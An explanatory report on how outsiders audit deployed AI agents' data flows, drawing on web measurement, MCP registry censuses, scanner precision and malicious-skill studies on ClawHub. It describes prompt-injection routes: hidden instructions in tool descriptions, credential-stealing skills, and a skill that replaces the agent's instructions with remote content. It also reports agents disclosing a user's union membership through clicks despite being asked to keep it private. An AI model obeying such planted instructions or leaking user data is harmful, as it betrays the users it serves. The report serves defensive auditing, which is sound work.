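# Auditing deployed AI agents from the outside with web-measurement methods

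## What an outsider can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a program or an online service. Companies offer agents to the public for shopping, travel, office work and programming, and these agents handle their users' names, addresses, calendars and sometimes passwords. An agent is deployed if people outside its developer can use it. In an outside audit of a deployed agent, auditors without access to the company's servers try to find out which data leave the user's device, which companies receive them, and whether this matches the published policies. Their methods come largely from web measurement, a field of computer science that used automated browsers to record tracking on the web well before language models could operate a browser.

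The company that runs an agent has far better evidence about it than outsiders do. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, an operator's logs typically record every model call, tool use, memory read or write, and decision branch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, meaning they can give the system inputs and watch what it does. They can read a chatbot's answers, but an agent also visits pages, calls programs and fills in forms, and an outsider in the right place can record some of the resulting traffic.

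### One dinner reservation, many recipients

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tests eight commercial agents and describes a typical request to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check the user's calendar and reserve a table for a free time at the weekend. To handle the request, software attached to the browser sends the agent's model a description of the current page, the model returns an action such as clicking a link or typing into a field, and the software performs it. This loop repeats until the task ends.

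If an agent's browser runs on the user's laptop and its model runs on a company's servers, the prompt leaves the laptop immediately. The agent's provider then holds the prompt, and if it rents the model from another company, that company holds it too.

To read the calendar, the agent calls a tool server, a program that offers functions for agents to use. The agent usually calls it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool server can run on the laptop itself, in which case the agent's software starts it as a subprocess with the permissions of the user's own account (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). The tool server fetches the weekend's entries from the calendar company and returns them to the agent, which sends them to the model so that it can pick the free hour. The model company therefore receives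 the entry for Saturday's hospital appointment, although the user never typed anything about it.

The agent may also load a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. A restaurant skill might tell the agent to try one booking platform first and to enter a phone number in any form with a field for one. The skill therefore determines who receives data, even if its author receives none.

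The agent then searches the web, sending a search engine the query and a rough location. When it opens a restaurant's site, it contacts both the site and the companies whose code the page embeds, such as analytics services and advertising networks. The booking platform receives the name, phone number and reservation time, and passes them to the restaurant and perhaps to another firm that sends the confirmation message.

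Each of these transfers of particular information from one party to another is a data flow. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system that checks an agent's disclosures before the agent makes them, describes a flow by five parameters from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity: the sender, the recipient, the person the data concern, the type of information, and the principle under which it may be sent. In the booking, the agent sends the platform the user's phone number on the understanding that the restaurant will use it to confirm the table. If the agent sends the same number to an advertising network, the recipient changes and that understanding no longer holds, though the other three parameters stay the same.

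In this report, a third party is a company that receives data but is neither the user nor the provider of the service the user chose. A booking platform that the agent picked is therefore a third party, even though the booking could not happen without it. Because some third parties are necessary in this way, counting third-party recipients does not show how many violations occurred. In *AudAgent*, a tool that checks agents against their privacy policies, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) sort an agent's data flows into four directions: user to agent, agent to user, agent to third party, and third party to agent. They give most weight to flows from user to agent and from agent to third party, because the user may lose control of the data there.

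An agent can also reveal private information through its clicks, without anybody typing it. In the *AgentTell* (2026) experiments, agents learned a private fact about the user on one website, such as trade union membership, and then registered the user for an event on another. The user had asked the agent to keep the affiliation private, and the second site offered a neutral registration option as well as registration through several organisations. Agents that had read the affiliation registered through the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions, and the second site's operator could infer the membership from that click alone. A dinner booking can reveal information in the same way, since a filter for halal or gluten-free kitchens discloses something about the diner. An auditor who searches only the text typed into forms will miss these disclosures.

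### How a web census works

Before agents, researchers faced a simpler version of this tracing problem when they tried to find out which companies learn that somebody has opened a web page. *Online Tracking* (Englehardt and Narayanan, 2016) attempted a census of the million most popular websites, meaning an examination of every one. Its sampling frame, the list from which an auditor draws the items to examine, was a ranking that the company Alexa compiled from users of its browser toolbar.

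Their software, OpenWPM, automates an ordinary Firefox browser. The browser opened the homepage at each address on the list, waited until the page had loaded or 90 seconds had passed, and moved on without clicking anything. OpenWPM can record data in three places. All the browser's traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which stores requests and responses. A browser extension logs the functions that a page's scripts call, which reveals fingerprinting, or recognising a visitor by a combination of traits. A third instrument monitors the cookie files on disk. Every record includes the name of the visited site, so the researchers can later count the outside domains contacted by each site's page.

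The crawl ran for 14 days in January 2016, with 20 browsers working in parallel. It reached 917,261 sites and made over 90 million requests. The rented machine cost about $300 a month, so the crawl's computing cost was about $140. More than 81,000 third parties appeared on at least two sites, but only 123 appeared on more than 1% of sites. The count of 123 depends on prevalence, the share of a defined population that shows a given behaviour. Prevalence is meaningful here because both the population (sites that loaded) and the behaviour (a request to that third party) are explicit.

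Even in this tidy design, the researchers' choices affected the result. Counting every third party as a tracker overstates tracking, while the block lists they used to identify trackers understate it. When the researchers visited four inner pages of each of the top 10,000 sites as well as the homepage, the average number of third parties per site rose from 22 to 34. A stripped-down browser loaded about 30% fewer HTML files than Firefox on the same sites, largely because many sites sent it no advertisements. Some sites also block automated visitors or show them different pages.

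The main crawl also ran from a single data centre in the eastern United States. *RegTrack* (2026) crawled a shared list of popular sites from eight locations with different browsers and found that the user's location has a large effect on tracking. Inside the European Union, there was less tracking before consent, but it rose steeply after a click on "Accept". A crawl that never answers cookie banners therefore measures only part of the tracking a European user encounters.

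### What changes when the visitor is an agent

OpenWPM made the same visit a million times, whereas an agent chooses where to go based on its prompt. Ukani and colleagues asked their agents to find the cheapest price of shoes on a page with links to individual products. One agent, Amazon's Nova Act, clicked no links until they added an instruction to click each product's details button. The added instruction changed which pages the agent opened, and so which companies could have received data. Findings about an agent booking restaurants are therefore little evidence of what it would do when preparing tax returns.

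Behaviour also varies between runs of the same prompt. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular AI assistants that users install as Chrome extensions. To test whether the assistants build profiles of their users, the study repeated each experiment three times and kept the majority answer. This makes the result more stable but hides rare behaviour. If an assistant has a one-in-five chance of doing something in each run, the chance that it does so in at least two of three runs is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 0.104, so the majority rule would report the behaviour about one time in ten. The chance that it happens in at least one run is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. An auditor looking for transfers of personal data should probably report how many runs showed one, since a single transfer is enough to expose a user's medical record.

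OpenWPM could wipe its browser between sites, which made each visit independent of the one before, but nine of the ten assistants required a login. Where a service refused temporary e-mail addresses, Vekaria and colleagues reused one experimental Google account and deleted its history before each experiment. They could not rule out that the assistant's own servers kept a record, so earlier runs may have influenced later ones.

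The product can also change during an audit. On 19 September 2025, the agent Director ran a version of the Chromium browser that was 16 major releases out of date. By 13 November, when Ukani and colleagues were writing their paper, it ran a current one. Some of the agents they tested had no version numbers, so the researchers recorded the test date instead.

Traffic from an agent is good evidence about that agent but weaker evidence about what people see when they browse for themselves, which limits the use of agents as better crawlers. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared crawls by agents and by conventional crawlers with visits by human participants. The agents recorded more third-party tracking than the conventional crawlers and found more of the trackers that the participants had encountered, but they also triggered activity that appeared in no human visit.

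### What the documents reveal

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn by reading, before recording anything. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, usable without programming skill, suited to general tasks, and prominent by search volume, market value or the developer's standing. Its bar for agency is fairly high, since an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer. Canale and Soulis, who want to find agents on company laptops, count as an agent any software that connects to a language model, turns its output into actions in a loop, and has tools to act with, so even a script of a few dozen lines can qualify. The two definitions cover very different sets of agents, so a percentage computed for one does not apply to the other.

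The Index has 45 fields for each of its 30 agents, 1,350 in total. Seven annotators filled them in from documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and governance documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They opened accounts and looked at interfaces where they could, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They found no information for 227 fields (17%). Among the 240 safety-related fields, 135 (56%) had no public information. That share was 66% for business products, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight of its safety fields, while the agents of Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

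An empty field means that the annotators found nothing public. The Index has a separate mark for confirmed absence, and its compilers acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. In that time 23% responded in some form, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. A customer cannot learn from the published record what testing the other companies do.

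The filled fields are more useful to an auditor of data flows. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so their users can attach tool servers that other companies run. Most depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which suggests that a separate model company often receives the prompts. Twenty-three are closed products, so an outsider cannot read their code. These details narrow down where an auditor should look, but they don't establish what data any agent sends.

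### Four observation points

An observation point is the place where the auditor records behaviour. Outsiders have four.

| Observation point | What it shows | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code of agents, tool servers and skills | What the software is able to do: which services it can call, which permissions it requests, which passwords its author left in the text | Closed products; whether a run ever reaches a given line of code; what the model decides | Little computing time per item; many hours of checking by hand, because scanners raise false alarms |
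| User's device | The content and first recipient of each transfer that leaves the device | Everything that happens after the first recipient; most activity of an agent that runs in the cloud | A dedicated machine, accounts and subscriptions; repeated runs, often by hand |
| Visited website | What an agent reads, clicks and types on that site, and the traits of its browser | All other sites and recipients; the prompt and the agent's reasons | A domain, a server and the work of building a believable page; access to each agent |
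| Public log, such as the change history of a public code repository | Traces of real use by many people over long periods | Private activity; agents that leave no recognisable mark | Almost nothing to read; considerable effort to tell agents from people |

Auditing published code takes little effort at first because a program does the first pass, and auditors can scan whole registries, the public catalogues of tool servers and skills. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that raised 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. Only 134 findings fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A person has to read the code to check the rest, and even a certain finding shows only what the program could do, not what it has done.

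Evidence collected on the user's device is more direct. Vekaria and colleagues put a proxy between Chrome and the internet and installed the proxy's certificate in the browser so they could read encrypted traffic. They then used each of ten assistants on 20 websites and found that one, Merlin, sent the user's raw query to Google Analytics, which they could not have learned from reading a web page.

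Researchers can also observe agents from the website's side by building a test site that records the agents visiting it. *FP-Agent* (2026) used one to record the browser traits and on-page behaviour of seven agents. This method works for closed products and agents that run in the cloud, because every browser agent has to load the page. It reveals nothing about the calendar company or the model company.

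Of the four, only public logs capture use that the auditor did not stage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how open sources might reveal AI systems that have escaped human control, includes public repositories among the traces that anyone can monitor. Coding agents leave marks in the change histories of these repositories. Experts interviewed for the study cautioned that programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public repositories, so the logs may cover a shrinking share of coding agents' activity.

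### On the user's machine or in the provider's cloud

How much an outsider can see from each observation point depends on where the agent runs, and at least two of its parts, the browser and the model, can run in different places. Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Director drive a browser on a remote server. Perplexity's Comet and Amazon's Nova Act run the browser on the user's machine. Browser Use offers both options and is the only one of the eight that lets the user keep the model on the device. The other seven send page descriptions to a model on someone else's servers, wherever the browser runs.

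In the sushi booking example, a local browser loads the restaurant pages on the laptop, and the proxy records every tracker they contact, the form sent to the booking platform, and the page descriptions sent to the model. A cloud browser loads the same pages in the provider's data centre. The laptop then exchanges messages with only one company, and the proxy records the prompt, the answer and little else. The pages still contact trackers, but from the data centre, so the absence of trackers from the proxy's records doesn't mean that the agent contacted none. Canale and Soulis exclude cloud agents from their detection tool because these agents leave no footprint on the laptop. For cloud agents, the visited website becomes the main source of evidence.

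An auditor cannot record traffic beyond the first server. A proxy works on her own device because she can make its browser trust the proxy's certificate. She cannot do this on the provider's server, and traffic from that server to a model company, an analytics firm or a storage service never crosses a network she controls. Vekaria and colleagues faced this limit with nine of their ten assistants, which send the query to their own server first. They report that the server then calls the chosen model. This is a reasonable inference, since the browser's request contained the model's name, but no outsider recorded the transfer. It is also unknown how much of the page the server forwarded, or whether anyone else received it.

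The tenth assistant, ChatGPT for Google, contacted chatgpt.com straight from the browser. An audit that counted third-party domains would therefore charge it with a transfer to a model company and acquit the other nine, although six of those nine had a model from OpenAI or Google as their default. The difference lies in the plumbing. (These products mostly answer questions about web pages and do few errands, so the proportions need not hold for full agents, but the routing problem is the same.)

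Domain names are misleading in other ways too. Vekaria and colleagues call a request first-party if its domain matches that of the assistant's website, which is almost the only rule an outsider can apply at scale. Canale and Soulis list the routes for which this rule fails. Cloud platforms resell models under a customer's own subdomain, aggregators forward requests to many model companies from a single address, and relays offer a company's model under an arbitrary name. On most agents, changing a single setting switches between these routes.

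An assistant's behaviour sometimes hints at what its servers store. Vekaria and colleagues told each assistant facts about an invented user and later asked about them in a new browser tab. Some assistants still answered correctly, which suggests a stored profile. But two of these, Sider and Monica, also answered yes to some questions in control runs where nobody had supplied the facts, so a yes alone is weak evidence of a profile. For agents that a vendor builds into business software, Bollinger and colleagues observe that even the paying client sees only a filtered view of its own activity. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls on cloud companies to offer researchers a controlled interface that would expose a minimum of such signals without revealing the model. Without something like this, an outside auditor can establish what reached the provider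 but has to rely on the provider's word for the rest.

### From a vague question to a measurable one

An auditor can answer "Do AI agents leak personal data?" by measurement only after defining the unit to count, the population the result will describe, the behaviour that counts as a leak, and the point from which to observe it.

In the restaurant case, the unit is one run, in which one agent with a fresh account handles one booking prompt, from the first word to the end of the task. The population is the 300 booking runs produced by giving the same 30 prompts to each of ten named browser agents that work on the user's machine. The user's phone number is a marker value, a unique invented item that the auditor can trace if it later appears in traffic. The behaviour is a request that carries this number, in plain or encoded form, to any company other than the agent's provider, its model company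 and the booking platform. The observation point is a proxy on the laptop. The auditor can now ask in what share of the 300 runs the laptop sends the invented number to a company outside those three.

Suppose a hypothetical audit runs ten agents 30 times each and finds the behavior in 30 of the 300 runs, or 10%. If all 30 runs belong to one agent, then 10% of the agents are responsible, and the remedy is to avoid or repair that product. If that agent also handles half of all real bookings, about half of real bookings are exposed. If instead each agent has three such runs, all of them sometimes show the behavior, and the cause may well be something they share, such as a tracker on a popular booking site. Because the same experiment could be reported with any of these percentages, the unit (runs, agents or real bookings) has to be settled before the first run.

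The treatment of failures also changes the share of runs with a leak. If 60 of the 300 runs break off before the agent reaches a form, the 30 runs with a leak are 10% of all runs but 12.5% of the 240 in which the number could have leaked from a form. Englehardt and Narayanan similarly computed their results over the 917,261 sites that loaded and left out the rest of the million. Either denominator is defensible if the auditor names it. If the result were zero, the auditor could say only that no request with the number went from the laptop to an outside company in these runs, since the provider's server may still have passed it on.

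## Listing agents and tools and scanning their published code

To generalize beyond a few named agents, an auditor needs a sampling frame (a list to sample from), but no complete list of agents exists. Companies offer agents on their own websites, programmers publish them as code, and a platform's store, such as OpenAI's for custom GPTs, holds only what people built on that platform. Tool servers and skills are easier to list because their developers enter them in public registries for users to find, so the large counts cover these parts of the agent ecosystem.

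### From several catalogues to one list

In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of MCP projects from six online markets between July and September 2025. Each market publishes its entries differently, so they wrote a separate module for each to convert the entries to a common format. Some markets cap the number of search results or use puzzles to block automated visitors. Their crawler varied its search terms and spread requests over several network addresses, and it retrieved 18% more entries than it did without these measures.

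The same project often appears in several markets, sometimes under slightly different names. Guo and colleagues treated a shared repository address on GitHub, which hosts most of this code, as the strongest evidence that two entries were the same project. They also compared names, descriptions, authors and licences. Their program merged pairs above a similarity threshold, and a person checked the borderline ones. Merging reduced the six markets' 47,426 server listings to 16,950.

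Matching listings can count one program twice or merge different programs. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 139 servers that registries listed twice, once under the developer's old GitHub account and once under a new one. Comparing addresses would count each of these servers twice. On npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao also found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an affix such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of these groups the packages had different maintainers, so an auditor who merged them by name would often merge unrelated programs.

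The next step is to discard invalid or inactive entries. Guo and colleagues removed 8,890 of their 16,950 server entries, including placeholder repositories, unmodified copies of other projects, untouched templates and projects without a change in twelve months. Their filter was 93.5% accurate in a manual check of 500 entries. The inactivity rule is debatable, because an abandoned tool server can still be running on a user's laptop with access to their calendar. They also seem not to have applied the rule strictly, since 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year.

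Finally, the auditor has to check that each entry is what it appears to be. The npm registry has no category for MCP servers, so Li and Gao collected packages with "mcp" in the name and kept those that depend on a known MCP development kit. This excludes unrelated packages that happen to have "mcp" in their names, but also misses servers whose developers wrote the protocol code from scratch.

### Why three counts of MCP servers differ

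These choices explain most of the disagreement about the size of the MCP ecosystem. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official public MCP registry, provides a third count.

| Count | Study | Collected | Catalogues | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67,057 servers | Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | Four MCP indexes, Smithery and npm | Total across registries |
| 8,401 projects | Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | Six MCP markets | Merged across markets, then filtered |
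| 21,643 servers | Kraishan | August 2026 | Official MCP registry | One entry per server, dead repositories included |

The two counts from 2025 describe almost the same summer and largely the same markets. Before merging, Guo and colleagues had 47,426 server listings, about 20,000 fewer than Li and Gao. One catalogue, MCP Store, is large enough to account for that gap: it listed more than 20,000 servers, and only Li and Gao crawled it. They describe no merging across registries and mention that some links lead to the same repository. Nearly all the remaining distance between 67,057 and 8,401 arose after the crawl, when Guo and colleagues merged duplicates and discarded dead projects. (Their 8,401 also includes 341 clients, the programs that connect an agent to tool servers, so the count of servers is 8,060.)

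The official registry's oldest records date from September 2025, so neither earlier count included it. It covers one catalogue, and 2,548 of its entries point to repositories that no longer exist. The data do not support a collapse in the summer of 2025 or a partial recovery afterwards, although plotting the three figures by date would appear to show both.

### Entries that disappear before the crawl

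Scans of published code miss anything deleted before the crawl. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned 31,132 of them. They dropped 7,353 entries, 17.3% of the crawl, because the repositories behind them no longer existed. Of the scanned skills, 5.2% contained a high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions or deliberately obscured code. If marketplaces and authors delete malicious skills sooner than harmless ones, the surviving skills look safer than the full set that users could once install. Liu and colleagues warn that this survivorship bias may make their 5.2% too low.

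The 5.2% corresponds to about 1,619 skills. If 20% of the deleted skills, or 1,471, also had such a pattern, the share among all 38,485 skills would be 8.0%. Without any assumption about the deleted skills, the share could be anything from 4.2% (if none had the pattern) to 23.3% (if all did). The upper figure is implausible, but the scan alone does not rule it out.

Later evidence suggests the worry is justified. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, has a public skill registry called ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed that 627 of 66,157 skills from that registry were malicious. On 15 July 2026 the registry's records still identified only 23 of the 627, so a census started that day would have missed the other 604.

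Researchers can recover some deleted entries. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, took the names of malicious skills from security companies' disclosures and reconstructed deleted ones from the change histories of the repositories that had hosted them. But public records can disappear too. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, copied a public archive of ClawHub's skill files in March 2026, and the archive was inaccessible by June. Auditors who may need to examine past entries should save dated copies from the start.

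### Estimating what no list contains

Merging the catalogues shows how many items they list in total, but not how many are missing from all of them. An auditor can estimate the missing number by applying capture-recapture to two lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in a second catch carry the mark.

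Suppose registry A lists 8,000 tool servers, registry B lists 5,000, and 2,500 servers appear in both. Half of B's entries are then also in A. If a server's presence in B has no bearing on its chance of being in A, then A holds about half of all servers, and the total is about 16,000:

8,000 × 5,000 ÷ 2,500 = 16,000

The two registries contain 10,500 different servers, so about 5,500 are in neither.

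The estimate is too low if one registry copies from the other. For example, if developers submitted 4,000 servers to B, of which 1,500 were also in A, the estimate would be 8,000 × 4,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 21,300. If B's operator then copied another 1,000 from A, B would list 5,000 servers and the overlap would rise to 2,500. The estimate would fall to 16,000, although the number of servers in existence had not changed. Popularity also lowers the estimate, because well-known servers tend to get into every registry and obscure ones into none. Failed matches raise the estimate. If the auditor recognises only 2,000 of the 2,500 shared servers, it rises from 16,000 to 20,000.

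The MCP markets of 2025 look like an extreme case of overlap. MCP.so listed 16,646 servers and MCP Market 14,280, yet Guo and colleagues found only 16,950 distinct servers in all six markets. Unless the markets list many projects twice, the two must have shared at least 13,976 servers, and the formula then gives a total of at most about 17,000. An auditor who relied on those two markets would probably have concluded that almost nothing was missing, but MCP Store alone listed more than 20,000 servers that summer. That comparison is rough because MCP Store has duplicates and empty entries. Guo and colleagues also give two figures for the share of projects in more than one market, 41.9% and 32.3%, and neither is easy to reconcile with their counts.

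### Scanning the MCP registry

Once the list is ready, the auditor downloads the code and runs a scanner, a program that searches it for patterns associated with known problems. Kraishan used 31 patterns in eight classes. One class covers tool servers that accept connections from anyone. A typical sign is a line of code that switches authentication off or makes the program listen on all of the computer's network connections. Another class covers command injection, in which text from outside ends up in a command the computer runs.

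The scan had source code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers, or 66.3%. Only 17,190 servers had a usable GitHub address, and of these, 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed and 289 failed for other reasons. Kraishan excluded the remaining servers in the registry from every percentage instead of assuming that they were clean.

The scanner flagged 2,183 of the 14,353 servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.14% of all servers) with a finding in a high-severity class. To learn how many findings were real, Kraishan labelled 414 cases by hand: 294 findings (42 from each of seven classes) and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The scanner's precision, the share of its findings that were real, varied widely between classes.

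| Class and severity | Servers flagged | Real among 42 checked | Observed prevalence | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts connections from anyone (high) | 1,373 | 30 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Command injection (high) | 152 | 7 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Forwards the caller's credential (high) | 98 | 33 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Fetches outside addresses without checks (medium) | 191 | 30 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
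| Claims over-broad permissions (medium) | 127 | 10 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys insecurely (medium) | 99 | 16 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Leaves the version of outside code open (low) | 425 | 39 | 2.96% | 2.75% |

The last column is the observed prevalence multiplied by the precision. For servers that accept connections from anyone, 30 of 42 alarms were real, so about 981 of the 1,373 flagged servers have the problem, or 6.83% of all servers scanned. Few servers fall into more than one class, so Kraishan could combine the three high-severity classes to get about 7.6% instead of 11.14%.

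The eighth class is instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description, an attack that security researchers have often demonstrated. The scanner found none in 14,353 servers, so crude versions are rare in the official registry, although a simple text pattern would miss a disguised one. Li and Gao found 18 suspicious descriptions in other registries, most of them in demonstrations.

Users can learn little about a server's safety from its popularity. A repository's number of stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings (0.008), though popular servers did somewhat better after adjustment for size and age. Larger programs had more findings, partly because more code gives every pattern more chances to match. The strongest contrast was between connection methods. Of the servers that declared an older, now deprecated method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3%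 of those that used its replacement.

### What a precision correction repairs

The correction removes false alarms class by class, which also changes the ranking. Command injection goes from the fourth most common problem to the rarest. Its precision is so low because a pattern can find a line that runs a command, but the line is dangerous only if an outsider's text can reach it, which depends on the rest of the program. Someone comparing the raw output of two scanners could easily mistake such a difference in precision for a difference between registries. Kraishan makes this point about earlier MCP studies, including that of Li and Gao, whose scanner flagged 833 servers in four registries. They checked 41 of the flagged servers from one registry and judged 37 of the flags correct, a precision of 90%.

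The correction does not account for problems the scanner missed. Two of the 120 files without an alarm contained a real problem, and in both the server forwarded the caller's credential. Kraishan calls this miss rate of 1.7% small and treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. But the rate is per file, and the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner would have missed a problem in about 4,000 files, while it flagged only 98 servers for forwarding credentials. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true prevalence could be well above 7.6%.

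Another problem is that the 42 labels in each class measure how often a single finding is real, whereas the table counts servers. This makes the corrected figure too low, because a server with several findings in one class is more likely to have at least one that is real. If a server had two independent findings, each with a 71% chance of being real, it would have a 92% chance of a real problem. Findings in the same program are rarely independent, so the actual error is smaller than this example suggests.

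Other uncertainties could move the result either way. One person did all the labelling, with only 42 labels per class. For servers open to any connection, the 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. The 7,290 servers without downloaded code may be better or worse than the rest. Kraishan also did not run any server, so nobody knows how many of the real findings an attacker could exploit.

### Software that changes after the scan

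A scan applies only to the version the auditor downloaded. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, the packages they install or the network address they use. They make up about 21% of the whole registry, which includes servers with a single version that have had no opportunity to change. Among the servers that did change, the median time to the first change was zero days.

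Of the servers with multiple versions, 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. This figure overstates the risk because it counts every edit to a description, even a spelling correction. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host deserve more attention, because existing users' data may then go to a new place without notice. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but the registry provides no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

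Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that hasty development produces both. If so, an auditor who cannot read the code could use frequent changes as an easily checked warning sign.

The comparison also leaves out tool definitions, the most important part of a tool server, because the registry does not record them. These definitions describe what functions a server offers and when the model should call them. A calendar server could add a function that uploads the whole address book, and its registry entry would stay the same. Many users would receive the new function automatically because, as Li and Gao point out, a common way of starting these servers downloads the latest version every time. An auditor should therefore keep the exact files behind each finding, with their date and version number.

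### When scanners disagree

Skills are harder to scan than tool servers because the harmful part may be ordinary English, such as an instruction to back up the user's configuration files to "our secure cloud storage". Liu and colleagues therefore combined text patterns with a language model that read each flagged skill. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled, the patterns alone had a precision of 71.4% and found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills. Adding the language model raised precision to 86.7% but reduced the share of vulnerable skills found to 82.5%. Four of the eight remaining false alarms were security tools that have a legitimate reason to read passwords. The complete scanner flagged 26.1% of the 31,132 skills, under a broad definition of vulnerability that included both theft and careless programming.

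ClawHub shows the verdicts of three scanners for its skills. One uses a language model, one searches for patterns, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. Xiong and Zhang compared them on a copy of the registry from June 2026. Of 65,175 skills, 61,990 had a clear verdict from all three, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). The share of skills an auditor reports as suspicious could therefore vary widely, depending on how many scanners have to agree.

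Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' verdicts with human judgments, whereas *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which also examines disagreement among ClawHub's scanners, had relied on an automated label. Two annotators labelled 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose current files exactly matched archived copies. They did not see the scanners' verdicts, and after discussion they decided that 69 of the skills deserved a closer look by a person. When the results are weighted to represent the whole pool, the language model had flagged 61% of the skills that deserved a closer look, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The annotators also wanted a closer look at about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

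This standard covers more than malice, which puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage because antivirus programs look for malware, not careless handling of private data. The pool also contains only skills that had not changed since March, so its percentages may not hold for the whole registry. Even so, a clean verdict from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is harmless.

Some skills are also used much more than others. The top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads and the top 1% received 21.36%, while the less popular half received 18.79%. A problem in a few hundred popular skills can therefore reach more people than a problem in 30,000 obscure ones, so an estimate of exposure has to weight skills by use. Download counts are a poor measure of use because publishers can inflate them.

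### A few publishers behind most malicious skills

In early 2026 attackers flooded ClawHub with malicious skills. Publication required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, the security company Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. A larger scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and later reports put the total at 1,184. (*ASTELD* credits the 824 to the company Bitdefender, whereas *ClawHub Security Signals* describes it as an update by Koi.)

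Other counts from the same registry are much lower. In Snyk's *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 in early February, or 1.9%. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. The scanner marked 534 skills (13.4%) as having a critical problem, so counting these instead of the confirmed cases would give a figure seven times as high. They counted multiple versions of a skill once, but counted it again if an attacker republished it under a new name or account.

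Attackers published malicious skills in bulk. *From Instructions to Exploits* found 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 it examined, or 0.95%. Two accounts published 88% of them, one with 354 and the other with 198. Without those accounts, 75 malicious skills remain among 65,605, or 0.11%. The prevalence of malicious skills on ClawHub therefore depended mostly on how many skills two accounts published, and it fell when those skills disappeared from the registry. An auditor should report the number of publishers next to the number of skills and repeat the calculation without the largest publishers.

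The same concentration can distort the evaluation of scanners. *MalSkillBench* contains 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, and two accounts published 81% of them. Most ask the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal recognised 87.9% of these skills, but only 21.6% of the full benchmark, which adds more than 3,000 generated skills with a wider range of attacks. The high score came from skills that delivered malware, of which VirusTotal caught 99.3%. It caught only 9.1% of the skills that stole credentials directly. Both overall figures depend on the mixture of attacks in the test, so neither is the scanner's true detection rate. An auditor who validates a scanner on the malicious skills available may mostly learn how well it detects one campaign.

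### What published code leaves open

A skill may declare that it needs access to files or the command line, but this declaration is weak evidence of the access it has or uses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the standard for skills does not require anyone to enforce the declaration. A skill can use more than it declares, or never use what it declares. Its access also depends on the software running it. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on one Anthropic product and can run with all the user's privileges on another.

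Formal declarations are also rare. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for signs of twelve sensitive capabilities and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from a formal declaration. The rest came from the text, where an example command or a web address is enough for a match. A restaurant skill that mentions a booking site's address would count as having network access even if no agent ever opened that address.

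Some skills fetch part of their instructions only when they run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills. A skill for the agent social network Moltbook instructs the agent to check regularly for a new version and replace its instructions with whatever the site returns. The site's operator can therefore change the agent's behaviour at any time, and an auditor who reads the published file sees only the address the new instructions will come from.

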